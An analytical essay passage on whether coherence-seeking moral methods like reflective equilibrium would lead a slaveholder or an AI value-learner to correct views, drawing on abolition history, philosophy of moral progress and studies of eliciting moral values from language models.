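- For account, the theory gets one penalty point for every judgment it contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every implication the person does not hold. Dividing the points by the number of questions under discussion gives x.
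- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of questions the theory settles.
- For faithfulness, x is the number of starting judgments the person has denied or dropped, divided by the number of questions.

The computer first picks the theory that scores best with the person's judgments, then the judgments that score best with that theory, and continues until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues proved that this process always stops and that no step lowers the score. It can stop short of the best possible score, but it reached that score in 95 percent of 500 trials with random starting judgments. They used the weights 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in their examples and leave open how anyone should choose them.

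No part of the formula measures whether a judgment is true, or what anybody else thinks of it.

### A planter in the 1830s

Beisbart and colleagues tested the model on seven sentences with no content, connected only by which implied which. Their pattern suits a planter surprisingly well. (The meanings given to the sentences here are invented.) Two of the sentences are principles:

- Equal liberty: every human being has a right to liberty.
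- White liberty: white people have a right to liberty, but black people need masters.

The other five are judgments that a planter might have started with.

| Starting judgment | Under equal liberty | Under white liberty |
|---|---|---|
| It is a sin to sell a man away from his wife | True | Left open |
| It is wrong to enslave a free black man | True | False |
| It is wrong to enslave a white man | True | True |
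| A planter may own black field hands | False | True |
| Freed slaves could not support themselves | Left open | True |

A planter could hold all five judgments without flatly contradicting himself, and many probably did. The judgments about liberty came from the Revolution, and the one about marriage came from church. Calhoun's 1837 speech supplied a theory for the last two. But the set is untidy. The planter scores 0.82 if he keeps all five as separate principles, and 0.99 if he adopts either equal liberty or white liberty and adjusts his judgments to match.

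The two principles tie because each costs him two of his five judgments. With equal liberty, he must deny that he may own field hands, and he drops the claim that freed slaves could not support themselves because his theory no longer supports it. With white liberty, he must accept the enslavement of free black men, and he drops his objection to selling husbands. (The model is harsh in making people drop beliefs just because their theory doesn't explain them.)

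Beisbart and colleagues print one run from this starting point in full, and with these meanings the planter ends up a consistent defender of slavery. He first adopts white liberty and a separate principle against selling husbands, and stops objecting to the enslavement of free black men. He then drops the separate principle because his theory is simpler without it, and finally drops the judgment it supported. He could just as easily have adopted equal liberty at the first step, where two theories had the same score and the computer chose between them at random.

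### Giving up slavery or narrowing who counts

Both outcomes have historical counterparts. James Birney, a former Alabama planter, freed his slaves in 1834 and became a leading abolitionist. Others continued to accept slavery and narrowed the principles that conflicted with it. The golden rule seemed to forbid treating others as slaves, but the South Carolina Baptist Richard Furman argued in 1822 that it did not require a master to free anyone. He reasoned that a father who wants his son to obey him does not have to obey his son. Some ministers changed the marriage vow for enslaved couples, having them promise to stay together until death "or distance" parted them.

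Chief Justice Roger Taney gave the clearest example of resolving an inconsistency while keeping slavery in the Dred Scott case of 1857. The Declaration of Independence says that all men are created equal, yet many of the men who adopted it owned slaves. Taney reasoned that these men were too honorable to have contradicted themselves so badly, so they could not have meant to include black people. In 1859 Arkansas ordered free black people to leave the state or face enslavement, which follows naturally from the belief that black people need masters.

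In the model, a small change in the starting judgments is enough to break the tie.

| What the planter starts with | Best-scoring principle |
|---|---|
| All five judgments | Tie |
| All except the objection to selling husbands | White liberty |
| All except the judgment that he may own field hands | Equal liberty |
| Neither of those two judgments | Tie |
| All five, but he thinks owning field hands is wrong | Equal liberty |

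The last row, a case that Beisbart and colleagues ran, describes someone like Patrick Henry, who already condemned his own slaveholding. The other changes correspond to Rawls's rules about which judgments to admit. Rawls suggested discarding judgments that a person makes hesitantly. If the planter only hesitantly thinks it is wrong to sell husbands, this rule removes that judgment, and he ends up defending slavery. Rawls also excluded judgments in which a person has a stake. This rule removes the planter's belief that he may own field hands, and he ends up condemning slavery.

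The rule about hesitation looks like a mistake in this case. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports a similar worry about a person on the far right whose attachment to equality is weak and unclear, but might have grown stronger if the person had found principles to support it.

The rule against self-interest seems suited to correcting the planter's judgment, but it would also exclude enslaved people's judgment that slavery was wrong, because they had more to gain from abolition than anyone. Many of them were also frightened or angry, which Rawls counted as poor conditions for judging. That leaves the bystanders, and many white people who owned no slaves approved of slavery.

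Facts can also break the tie between equal liberty and white liberty. The 1830 census counted about 320,000 free black people in the United States, so a planter who looked would have found many who supported themselves. White liberty, as stated, implies that they could not. The planter could then adopt equal liberty, or rewrite his principle to say that black people's liberty does not matter whether or not they need masters, which no census can refute.

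Without the false belief about freed slaves, the planter would have to give up one of his four remaining judgments to accept equal liberty and two to accept the rewritten principle, so the model favors equal liberty. But the model counts every judgment equally. Beisbart and colleagues say it could give more weight to judgments that people hold more firmly, and a man whose whole fortune was in slaves would have held firmly to his right to own them. His choice therefore depends on how strongly he believes in that right compared with his other beliefs, and on whether he has reason to distrust the strength of that belief.

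### Does the method refine prejudice?

Richard Brandt thought that reflective equilibrium had no answer to this problem. He objected that a person's confidence in a judgment is no reason to think it credible, and that making judgments coherent cannot give them credibility they lacked at the start, since a fiction can be coherent too. Peter Singer and R. M. Hare made similar criticisms. The planter who concludes that liberty is only for white people seems to prove them right, since his views have become more consistent but worse.

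Defenders reply that this is mainly a problem for the narrow form of reflective equilibrium. In the wide form, the planter must also answer the best arguments against him and square his views with everything else he knows. They add that Brandt's method has the same problem, because society shapes the desires he relied on as much as it shapes judgments. A man raised among planters would have wanted what they wanted. This second reply is a fair criticism of Brandt, but it shows only that both methods have the problem.

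*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends the method with a stronger reply. It argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification must appeal to human judgment of some kind. However, Tristram McPherson argues in *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015) that the method describes our moral sensibilities but does not explain how moral knowledge is possible. Rawls himself once called it "a kind of psychology". If McPherson is right, a machine that perfectly applied the method to a planter's judgments would only describe that planter's morals.

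Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a related objection in 2010. They imagined someone who judges, calmly and with the relevant information, that we are morally required to kill people at random. This judgment meets Rawls's conditions, which concern how a person forms a judgment, not its content. The person could then build a coherent system around it. Defenders compare this person to a scientist who follows every laboratory procedure but will not give up creationism, which nobody blames on the procedures. T. M. Scanlon adds that we can accept that someone has reflected conscientiously without accepting that their conclusions are justified. We should look for the point where their reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better decision there.

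Scanlon's advice works well between people who share many beliefs. Birney could have asked a fellow planter why he kept his belief in slavery and gave up his objection to selling husbands away from their wives, and the planter might have struggled to answer. The advice would not help a machine whose designers had all made the same choice as the planter.

### Explaining a belief away

Singer proposed to deal with bad starting judgments by examining where they came from. Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that will kill five others, but acceptable to flip a switch that diverts the trolley so that it kills one person instead. Brain scans show more activity in areas associated with emotion when people consider the push. Singer argues that our ancestors evolved a strong reaction to killing at close quarters because, for most of human history,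 people could kill in no other way. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing became possible a million years ago or two hundred years ago, so he would disregard the reaction.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Applied to the planter, it runs as follows:

1. The planter believes that slavery is permissible because he profits from it and grew up among people who did.
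2. These causes would have led him to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. Therefore his belief is no evidence that slavery is permissible.

The argument removes the planter's judgment in favor of slavery, much as Rawls's rule against self-interest did, but it does not prove that slavery is wrong. That conclusion still depends on the remaining judgments. The argument has an advantage over Rawls's rule because its test is whether a person's interests explain the belief, not just whether the person has any. An enslaved man has an interest in freedom, but his knowledge of what slavery is like also explains why he condemns it. Birney condemned slavery against his own interests, so self-interest is a poor explanation of his view.

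Abolitionists' beliefs had causes too. A defender of slavery could have dismissed a Philadelphia Quaker's opinion as the product of growing up among people who condemned slavery. Debunking some moral beliefs but not others requires a view of which causes distort judgment and which improve it, and slaveholders had their own view. Reflection does not reliably correct distorted judgment either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral puzzles affected professional philosophers' answers, and that neither expertise nor time to reflect reduced the effect.

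Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium readily include debunking arguments among the background theories. Singer objects that a method that can absorb every criticism is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely accepts this but thinks it does little harm, because people using the method still may not exempt a favorite belief from scrutiny. That may satisfy a philosopher, who can add criticisms as they come up, but engineers programming the method would have to choose them beforehand. Slaveholding engineers in the 1850s might have included Cartwright's theory about runaways.

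### The coherent villain

Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor, who wants above all to make other people suffer. His values contain no contradiction, he knows all the facts, and no amount of reflection would change him. Philosophers disagree about what to say of him:

- Kantians think that he is impossible, because anyone who reasons consistently must come to respect other people.
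- Realists think that he is possible and that he is wrong, however coherent he may be.
- Sharon Street, an anti-realist, thinks that he is possible and has good reason to torture people, because a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values.

Many people find Street's conclusion about the ideally coherent Caligula repugnant and take it as an argument for realism. She can reply that our own values would give the rest of us every reason to stop him, and that he is far stranger than any cruel person who ever lived.

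She also thinks that Caligula is a worse problem for realists. If moral truth is independent of what anyone values, then coherent people can be completely wrong about it. Countless coherent sets of values are possible, and she compares a realist who assumes that ours is the true one to someone who assumes they have won a lottery. Richard Chappell replies in *moral lottery* (2011) that we know each lottery ticket has the same small chance because we know how lotteries work, but nothing obliges us to give every possible morality the same chance of being true.

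Chappell's reply seems right but incomplete. We don't have to treat "torture is good" as a serious candidate just because somebody could hold it consistently. But Calhoun could have dismissed the equality of the races on the same grounds. Chappell explains how a realist may go on trusting some moral beliefs, but not which people are right to do so.

Slaveholders, unlike Caligula, had commitments their critics could argue from. They loved liberty, went to church and objected to enslaving people like themselves. Reflective equilibrium is most likely to work on people like this, whose other beliefs already conflict with the practice they defend. It is least likely to work on a slaveholder who has followed Taney's example so thoroughly that none of his remaining beliefs conflict with slavery.

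### Asking the people affected

People who each reach a reflective equilibrium may still disagree with one another. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) models a community whose members all use the method. Every member was certain to reach an equilibrium, but the community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria, even when the model restricted how members deliberated. So there is little reason to expect that planters, Quakers and enslaved people would have reasoned their way to agreement.

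Several philosophers have therefore developed versions of reflective equilibrium that include the public. For their 2007 work on disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response. Others would use only the public's judgments about particular cases and leave the theory to philosophers. In his later work, Rawls hoped that people with different religions and philosophies could each find their own reasons to support the same political principles.

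Requiring everyone affected to take part is the most promising answer to the planter's tie. If the planter had to make his theory fit the judgments of the people he enslaved as well as his own, white liberty would have contradicted most of what they believed about themselves. They would have had to be able to answer without fear of their owners. A larger difficulty is that the planter must first accept that their judgments count. White liberty gives him a reason to refuse, because he thinks they do not know what is good for them. The requirement to include everyone affected is itself a moral principle, and a slaveholder could reject it for the same reasons he rejected abolition.

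### Searching a language model for coherent judgments

A language model trained on old texts contains many people's judgments about slavery but no single verdict. Developers could try to derive one by searching for the set of judgments that fits together best. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) did this with modern models and everyday moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

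The study used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. It takes a list of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and labels a few of them true or false at random. It then adds and changes labels, looking for a set in which no labels contradict one another and a language model can easily predict each label from all the others. The algorithm usually keeps a change only if it raises the total score on these two criteria, but early on it also accepts some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck on a set that no small change would improve. No one tells it which answers are right.

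Alizadeh and colleagues applied this to four pretrained models that had not yet learned from human ratings. They tested the labels on about 2,000 items from the collection of judgments used to train Delphi, and on about 1,000 questions for each of four kinds of moral reasoning. On the Delphi items, the coherent labels matched the human ones at least 81 percent of the time for every model, which was better than the chatbot versions of the same models. On questions of common-sense morality, the search raised the score of the smallest model, Mistral 7B, from 67 to 96 percent. Questions about which of two outcomes was more pleasant were harder, and the search raised Mistral's score only from 49 to 60 percent.

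They also tested for bias by combining 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 claims such as "women have the right to equal pay". The models were wrong about roughly 12 percent of these claims before the search and 4 percent after it. The chatbots were wrong about roughly 10 percent.

Some of the claims in the bias test are about the world as it is, but the test is scored as if everybody has every right. A model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country counts as biased, though it may just be describing what happens there. On the item about being "held in slavery or servitude", a model in South Carolina in 1850 would have had to give a false answer to pass. The search probably does well partly because it favors giving every group the same answer, which is always scored as correct on this test.

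These results are good evidence that models learn a lot of ordinary morality from reading, and that developers can extract it without paying raters. They don't show that coherence leads to correct moral views, because the standard of correctness was the opinion of present-day people, mostly English speakers, whose writing resembles what the models had read. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the search works only for ideas that are already prominent in the model. They also cite earlier work showing that a search for consistency alone can pick out an irrelevant feature of the text.

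A model trained on texts printed in the 1830s could contain at least two coherent sets of labels for claims about slavery. Suppose there are ten claims, and the model can predict each of a slaveholder's answers from the other nine with a probability of 0.95, and each of an abolitionist's with a probability of 0.90. (These figures are invented.) The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −0.5 for the slaveholder's set and −1.1 for the abolitionist's, compared with −6.9 for a muddled set in which each answer has a probability of 0.5. The search would reject the muddled set, but it would choose the slaveholder's set over the abolitionist's because the slaveholder's answers are slightly more predictable.

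The search is also narrower than the method Rawls described. It has no explicit principles and uses no arguments or evidence beyond what the model absorbed in training. It starts from random labels rather than anyone's initial judgments, so its results depend on the training text.

### Revising an AI system's principles

Matthew Brophy argues that developers already follow something like wide reflective equilibrium and wants them to use it deliberately. The text that a model learns from in pretraining resembles people's unexamined moral reactions. Human ratings filter these reactions into something closer to considered judgments. Written principles, such as those in Constitutional AI, help to organize the result, and testers look for cases where it fails by trying to provoke bad behavior.

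Brophy criticizes developers for using the written principles to correct the model but seldom revising the principles in light of the model's hard cases. Brophy proposes that they draft principles with help from the public, test them on specific cases with a wide range of people, compare them with moral theories, law and psychology, and revise whatever conflicts. Software would score how well the model's judgments, the principles and the background theories fit together, and people would review the principles if conflicts persisted. Brophy also suggests having several models argue from different moral theories, and asks developers to include marginalized communities.

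Brophy has not tested the proposal and acknowledges its limits. A language model doesn't hold moral beliefs the way a person does, so the developers would do the reflecting. Their companies may also care more about avoiding scandal than about whether the principles are justified.

Being able to revise the principles would still be better than treating them as fixed. Engineers in the 1830s who had trained a machine on the United States Constitution might have seen its score fall because the document promised "the blessings of liberty" and also required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. The drop would have led them to reexamine those two passages. Abolitionist reviewers would have removed the requirement to return fugitives, while reviewers who agreed with Taney would have limited the promise of liberty to white people, and either change would have restored the score.

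## What moral progress is and what brought it about

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried more than half of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic. By the end of 1838, Parliament had outlawed the trade and freed the people enslaved in Britain's West Indian colonies. Most people now call this moral progress, meaning a change for the better in moral beliefs or practices. Planters and abolitionists could both make their beliefs coherent, so calling the change an improvement requires a standard other than coherence.

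Musschenga and Meynen (2017) add that whether a change counts as progress depends partly on what caused it. They argue that an architect who changes a design at random and happens to end up with a better house has not made progress in designing it. By the same reasoning, if Britain had given up slavery only because sugar was no longer profitable, enslaved people would have been better off, but British morals would not necessarily have improved.

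Beliefs, practices and views about who counts morally can each improve without the others. Michele Moody-Adams, quoted in Wikipedia's *Moral progress*, describes progress in belief as a deeper grasp of moral concepts people already have, and progress in practice as acting on that grasp or building it into institutions. Patrick Henry's beliefs about slavery were much better than his practice. British gentlemen gave up dueling, though their beliefs changed much less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell list nine types of moral progress, including a better understanding of who has moral standing. People can make this kind of progress by applying to everyone a rule they already apply to themselves, without adopting a new one.

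According to the historian Christopher Leslie Brown in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, British abolitionists opposed slavery, but none of them thought that freed people should be fully equal and able to do whatever they wanted. Like almost all Europeans of the time, abolitionists believed in racial inferiority in some form.

### Discovery, repair or drift

Moral realists think people discovered that slavery was wrong, much as they discovered that the earth goes round the sun. Michael Huemer argues for this by pointing out that slavery, torture, murder, capital punishment and colonialism have all declined sharply in recent centuries. He thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are true and people have come to see that they are.

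Thomas Nagel, also a realist, thinks that only some moral progress is discovery. In his view, the reasons against slavery were always available to anyone who could recognize that pain is bad for others as well as for oneself, but the case for freedom of religion depends on ideas about the state and the individual that nobody under feudalism had. If Nagel is right, a machine trained on medieval texts might have inferred that slavery was wrong, but not that heretics should be free to preach.

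Constructivists think that people make moral standards rather than find them, so progress means solving a problem or removing an incoherence. Philip Kitcher, a pragmatist, takes the problem-solving view. He thinks morality began as a remedy for "altruism failures", in which members of a group ignored one another's wishes and put the whole group at risk. He calls improvement "progress from" rather than "progress to" because it has no fixed destination. Removing an incoherence cannot be enough for progress, since Chief Justice Taney removed one by deciding that the Declaration of Independence did not cover black people. Under Kitcher's stricter test, a solution is justified if everyone affected would endorse it in a conversation where they were fully informed and sympathized with one another. Taney's decision would have failed that test.

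Skeptics suspect that values merely drifted and that we approve of the ones we ended up with. Suppose a society holds a view on each of ten moral questions and reverses two of those views, chosen at random, every century. People today would agree with the society of a century ago on eight questions, and with the societies of two and three centuries ago on an average of about 6.8 and 6.1. History would look to them like steady improvement, though people three centuries ago, looking ahead, would have seen steady decline in the same figures.

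Stuart Armstrong, who helped show how little behavior reveals about what people want, thinks that moral history contains both improvement and drift. When slavery ended, people who had been treated badly were treated better, and Armstrong thinks almost anyone in the past who knew the facts would have agreed that the slaves gained. But the same people would have thought that we had degenerated in other ways. We rarely see our second cousins, we gossip about celebrities instead of neighbors, and we let courts and officials defend our honor. Charles Gibson, who still defended the dueling code after it had vanished, would have said much the same. The balance between pride and humility, or between honesty and tact, seems to wander, and Armstrong sees no sign that it is getting better.

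This is awkward for Huemer, who lists only changes that a liberal would welcome. If the list also included the decline of the extended family, the pattern would look less like a steady approach to the truth. A realist can reply that we have forgotten something true about family and honor, or that there was no truth about them to forget, but needs some way to tell which reply is right. The decline is easier to explain on Kitcher's view, because solving one problem often creates another. Looser family ties, for example, freed many young people from their elders but also left many old people lonely.

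The skeptical reading fits honor and family well but slavery badly, because we don't need modern values to see that enslaved people gained from freedom. A skeptic can answer that slaveholders lost something too, and that some of them valued white supremacy for its own sake. In 1860 Mississippi's envoy to Georgia, William Harris, said his state would "rather see the last of her race" die than accept equality with black people. To call abolition an improvement overall, we have to count enslaved people's gains as heavily as slaveholders' losses, which is the principle Harris rejected.

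In *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, the philosopher Catherine Wilson looks for a middle way between timeless moral truth and the view that moral judgments only express a tribe's preferences. She rejects the second view and finds the first puzzling, asking whether it was already true at the big bang that slavery was wrong. She proposes that "we" have learned that slavery is wrong, as we have learned that water is H₂O, through argument, protest and experiment. This "we" includes the ancient slaveholders, just as "we" sent a man to the moon although most of us had nothing to do with it. She doubts that we could learn in the same way whether old people should live with their families or in care homes. This distinction is close to Armstrong's. Her account describes abolition well, but her argument that ancient slavery must have been wrong, because otherwise we would have learned nothing,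 won't persuade a skeptic who thinks we did learn nothing.

### The campaign in Britain

If people did learn that slavery was wrong, British abolition is the best case for studying how, because the campaigners left good records. Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, but Parliament quickly dismissed the petition. In 1787 a dozen men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to abolish the trade. The society published pamphlets and sent Thomas Clarkson, a recent Cambridge graduate, around the country to collect evidence.

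Manchester's abolitionists turned opposition to the slave trade into a mass movement. In December 1787 they drew up a petition, advertised it in newspapers across the country and wrote to the mayors of other towns asking them to send petitions too. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) reports that about 11,000 people signed, a fifth of the town's population. More than a hundred petitions reached Parliament within months. UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* notes that planters, merchants and shipowners petitioned in favor of the trade, so a count of petitions would have shown disagreement rather than consensus.

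| Year | Public campaign | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | More than 100 petitions | Limited how many captives a ship could carry |
| 1792 | 519 petitions with over 390,000 signatures | The Commons voted for gradual abolition and the Lords postponed it |
| 1807 | Little petitioning | Outlawed the British slave trade |
| 1833 | About one man in five signed | Passed the act to end colonial slavery |

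In 1791 the Commons rejected a bill against the slave trade by 163 votes to 88, according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*. William Dickson, a Scot working for the London committee, then spent three months touring Scotland, which sent more than a third of the petitions in the 1792 campaign.

Campaigners also stopped buying sugar. On January 5, 1792, a London debating society asked whether the British people had a moral duty to give up West Indian produce until the slave trade ended. According to a notice reprinted by the London Record Society (1994), one speaker held up an iron mask and explained how masters used it to punish slaves. At least 300,000 people joined the boycott, and sales of sugar from India rose more than tenfold, according to *The abolitionist campaigns*.

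Britain had about ten million people, and roughly 97 in 100 of them would have appeared in a machine's shopping data as people who had not joined the sugar boycott, even if that data was all it learned from. Many of these people were too young or too poor to buy much sugar, and some had presumably signed a petition but kept using sugar. Brown thinks this gap between belief and action is normal, and that people rarely organize their lives around their moral views.

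Formerly enslaved people told the public what the slave trade was like. Ottobah Cugoano published an attack on slavery in 1787, and Olaudah Equiano's autobiography, first published in 1789, went through nine editions in his lifetime. Animal Charity Evaluators, which studied the abolition movement for lessons about helping animals, concludes that before 1807 enslaved people influenced British opinion mainly through a few such writers. Brown adds that the white campaigners seldom asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves.

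Enslaved people in the colonies made their wishes clearer by revolting, but the effect on British opinion varied. In 1791 slaves in Saint-Domingue, the richest French colony, began a revolution that ended in 1804 with the founding of Haiti. It freed far more people than the British campaign had by then. But in Britain, opponents of abolition mentioned the danger of uprisings more often than supporters did, and Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* suggests that the link with revolution may have damaged the campaign. Later revolts seem to have helped it. Tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans rose at Christmas 1831, and the colony executed hundreds of them. White mobs also destroyed the missionaries' chapels, which outraged British churchgoers.

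The act of 1833 paid slave owners £20 million, about 5 percent of British GDP, and the slaves nothing. It made most of the slaves work for their former owners as "apprentices" until Parliament ended this in 1838. British taxpayers finished repaying the resulting debt in 2015.

### Whether abolition was likely

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free trade more attractive. If he was right, abolitionists only sped up a change that was already happening.

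Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) used trade statistics to dispute the first part of this argument. The New York Review of Books reports that they showed a sharp rise in the value of British trade with the West Indies between the early 1780s and the end of the century. Parliament outlawed a flourishing business, and Drescher thinks the public forced it to. His *Capitalism and Antislavery* (1986) gives free working men and women "a direct and decisive role" in ending slavery. Figueroa and Fouka cite an estimate that Britain's efforts against slavery cost it almost 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Most historians now accept that declining profits did not end the trade.

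The table supports Drescher less clearly for 1807 than for 1833. The largest campaign against the slave trade failed in 1792, and the act passed fifteen years later with little petitioning. Discovering Bristol credits the trade's opponents in Parliament rather than mass support. Both explanations could be true if the earlier campaigns had persuaded people who sat in Parliament in 1807, but a count of signatures would not show this.

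Brown goes further than Drescher. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that abolition was "very unlikely". Slavery had existed since the earliest records, it was still profitable, and Brown knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to stop. In his account, Britain's quarrel with its American colonies made slavery a political issue. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. After losing the war, many Britons wanted to show that their empire was still virtuous, and supporting abolition was a way to do that. Evangelicals and Quakers also had their own reasons to take up the cause.

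The philosopher William MacAskill relied on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that moral progress is fragile. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) points out in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that Brown emphasizes unusual circumstances, while MacAskill emphasizes activists' choices. MacAskill particularly admires Benjamin Lay, an eccentric Quaker who spent decades haranguing other Quakers about their slaves. In Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser complains that MacAskill credits such people and leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slaveholders. Lay changed the minds of some Quakers, but Schliesser is surely right about Haiti and the United States, where it took an army to free the slaves of South Carolina.

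One argument that abolition was contingent is that history contains only one lasting movement to ban slavery. 80,000 Hours suggests that if abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements, so that another could succeed if one failed. Events outside Britain weaken this argument. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, and Massachusetts courts had effectively ended slavery there by 1783, both before the London society existed. Haiti's revolution did not depend on British campaigners either. These cases were not fully independent, since Quakers and revolutionary ideas constantly crossed the Atlantic, but they suggest that abolition could have come about in more than one way. Once Britain had begun forcing other countries to give up the slave trade, nobody could observe what they would have done on their own.

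The lack of earlier movements also fits the view that abolition needed something new, such as industry. Figueroa and Fouka studied about 12,000 antislavery petitions from 1788 to 1833 and found that parishes sent more of them as they industrialized. To reduce the chance that some other local difference explained this, they used coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would grow. They also found that when Parliament voted on the details of abolition in 1833, industrialists were more likely than other members to support low compensation for slave owners and better terms for apprentices. Only one industrialist had a known link to slave ownership, compared with 30 percent of merchants.

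Self-interest doesn't explain all the votes. Only 7 percent of members with noble titles had links to slave ownership, yet titled members seemed, if anything, less willing than merchants to support abolition. They also used less language about harm and fairness in their speeches, while industrialists used more. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave power to people who already had little stake in slavery and more universal values. Part of what looks like a change in British moral views may therefore have been a change in who held power.

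Brown could accept much of this and still be right about the timing. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, which is a more cautious claim than saying it could have lasted forever. He also says that nobody can know how history would otherwise have gone. The evidence against Williams is strong, but the evidence that abolition was improbable is mostly that we haven't found anything that made it certain.

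The dispute also affects how we interpret moral progress. Huemer takes the worldwide shift against slavery as a sign that people everywhere were discovering the same truth. But if Brown is right that British ships and diplomats spread abolition, agreement among countries is weaker evidence for this, because it partly reflects British power. A moral realist could still say that Britain was right and used its power to spread the truth.

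### Which evidence each theory favors

Several philosophers have based general theories of moral progress on cases like this one. They wrote about people, so the advice below on value learning is an inference from their theories.

Elizabeth Anderson thinks power makes people morally blind. Those who answer to nobody can ignore complaints, and better arguments seldom change their minds because they are good at finding reasons for what suits them. Her remedy is contention, which includes protest, social movements and sometimes violent resistance. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes her example of John Newton, the slave trader who later became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade while he worked in it, and he came to regard it with horror only when abolitionists were seriously challenging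 it.

Anderson also thinks that we test moral principles by living under them. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) treats the societies that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as "experiments in living". Former owners and officials had their own ideas of what free labor meant, and freed people changed those ideas by contesting the terms of their work. Such experiments are more likely to correct biases if everyone affected helps to design and interpret them.

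A learner that followed Anderson would give more weight to complaints from people with little power, and to what the powerful said after someone had challenged them. It would treat silence as weak evidence of consent. This would have served it well in 1800, when it could have identified who had power without already knowing that slavery was wrong, because the law plainly stated who could sell whom. But contention alone is a poor signal. White Southerners organized, protested and finally went to war to keep slavery, and many of them sincerely believed that the North was oppressing them, so the learner would have had to judge power by something other than whether people felt wronged.

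Buchanan and Powell argue that people can come to care about outsiders when they are reasonably safe and comfortable, and when their culture gives them new norms and better ways to reason and to imagine other people's lives. Some conservatives argue that evolution made humans loyal to their own group and that this can't change much. Buchanan and Powell reply that early humans also traded, married and made alliances across groups, and that evolution left us adaptable.

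This suggests that a learner should trust people's judgments about outsiders more when those people are safe than when they face war, famine or panic. British history offers some support, since the antislavery campaign stalled in the 1790s during a conservative reaction to the French Revolution and revived in the following decade. Fear after Nat Turner's rebellion also contributed to the South's proslavery turn. But planters were among the most comfortable people in America and were still not inclusive, so a learner that relied on security alone would have trusted planters like Calhoun too much. Buchanan and Powell treat security as favorable to inclusion but not sufficient for it.

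A learner guided by Kitcher's ideal conversation would need different evidence. A tally of separate opinions records what people think before they have heard from one another. Kitcher would presumably be more interested in how opinions changed after slaveholders and slaves had each listened to the other side with sympathy. No such conversation took place. The debate of January 1792 came closer than most, since the speaker with the mask made the audience picture what slaves suffered, but nobody from a sugar plantation is known to have taken part. A learner would have had to estimate how the full conversation would have gone, and its estimate would have depended on what it had already learned about slaves and masters.

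Appiah extends his account of how dueling ended to the slave trade and Chinese footbinding. He argues that, as with dueling, people had long known these practices were wrong, and the practices ended when people began to feel disgraced by them. Footbinding had lasted close to a thousand years and faded in less than a hundred. Appiah thinks national pride contributed to ending the slave trade in Britain, as did the pride of working people, who resented a system that treated manual labor as fit only for slaves.

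If Appiah is right, a learner trying to tell whether a practice is wrong should rely more on the moral judgments people hold before it becomes shameful than on their feelings of honor. Changes in what embarrasses people may better predict when they will give the practice up. Feelings of honor can't establish what is right, since they also kept Hamilton's generation dueling.

Brown's history suggests that mutual accusation is another sign to look for. He takes the quarrel between British merchants and American planters over slavery as evidence of guilty consciences, because people do not blame one another for something they consider acceptable. An AI system processing the newspapers of the 1770s could have detected that both sides practiced slavery and accused each other of it, which would have been evidence of disapproval that neither side's conduct showed.

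### Measuring wider concern

These theories mostly rest on a few famous cases, which philosophers chose because they turned out well. Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, looked for a broader trend in English books from the 1830s to the 1990s. They chose 84 words in six groups: family, allies, marginalized people, outsiders such as foreigners and rivals, animals, and the environment. They measured how closely writers in each decade associated these words with concern and with indifference.

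Leach and colleagues' method, like the one that traced moral sentiment towards slavery, turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words around it. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which runs from −1 to 1. To take an invented example, if "sister" had an average similarity of 0.30 to words such as "care" and "sympathy", and 0.20 to words such as "neglect" and "apathy", the difference would be 0.10. Leach and colleagues put the differences on a common scale for each decade to compare them over time.

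Concern rose overall across the six groups. It rose more for words for marginalized people, including "pauper", "Jew", "disabled" and "woman", than for words for family and allies. By the end of the period, writers associated these words with concern about as strongly as they did words for allies, such as "colleague" and "companion". Leach and colleagues still found the overall rise after adjusting for a general rise in positive language and for how often each word appeared. They also found it in fiction and in a separate collection of American texts.

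The rise was modest and much smaller than the differences between groups. Over the whole period, family words averaged 1.48 on the common scale and words for outsiders averaged −0.49. There was no sign that the lowest-scoring words had gained more than the highest-scoring ones. Concern did extend outward to marginalized people, as the popular image of an expanding moral circle suggests, but much of the change was a general increase that included family members.

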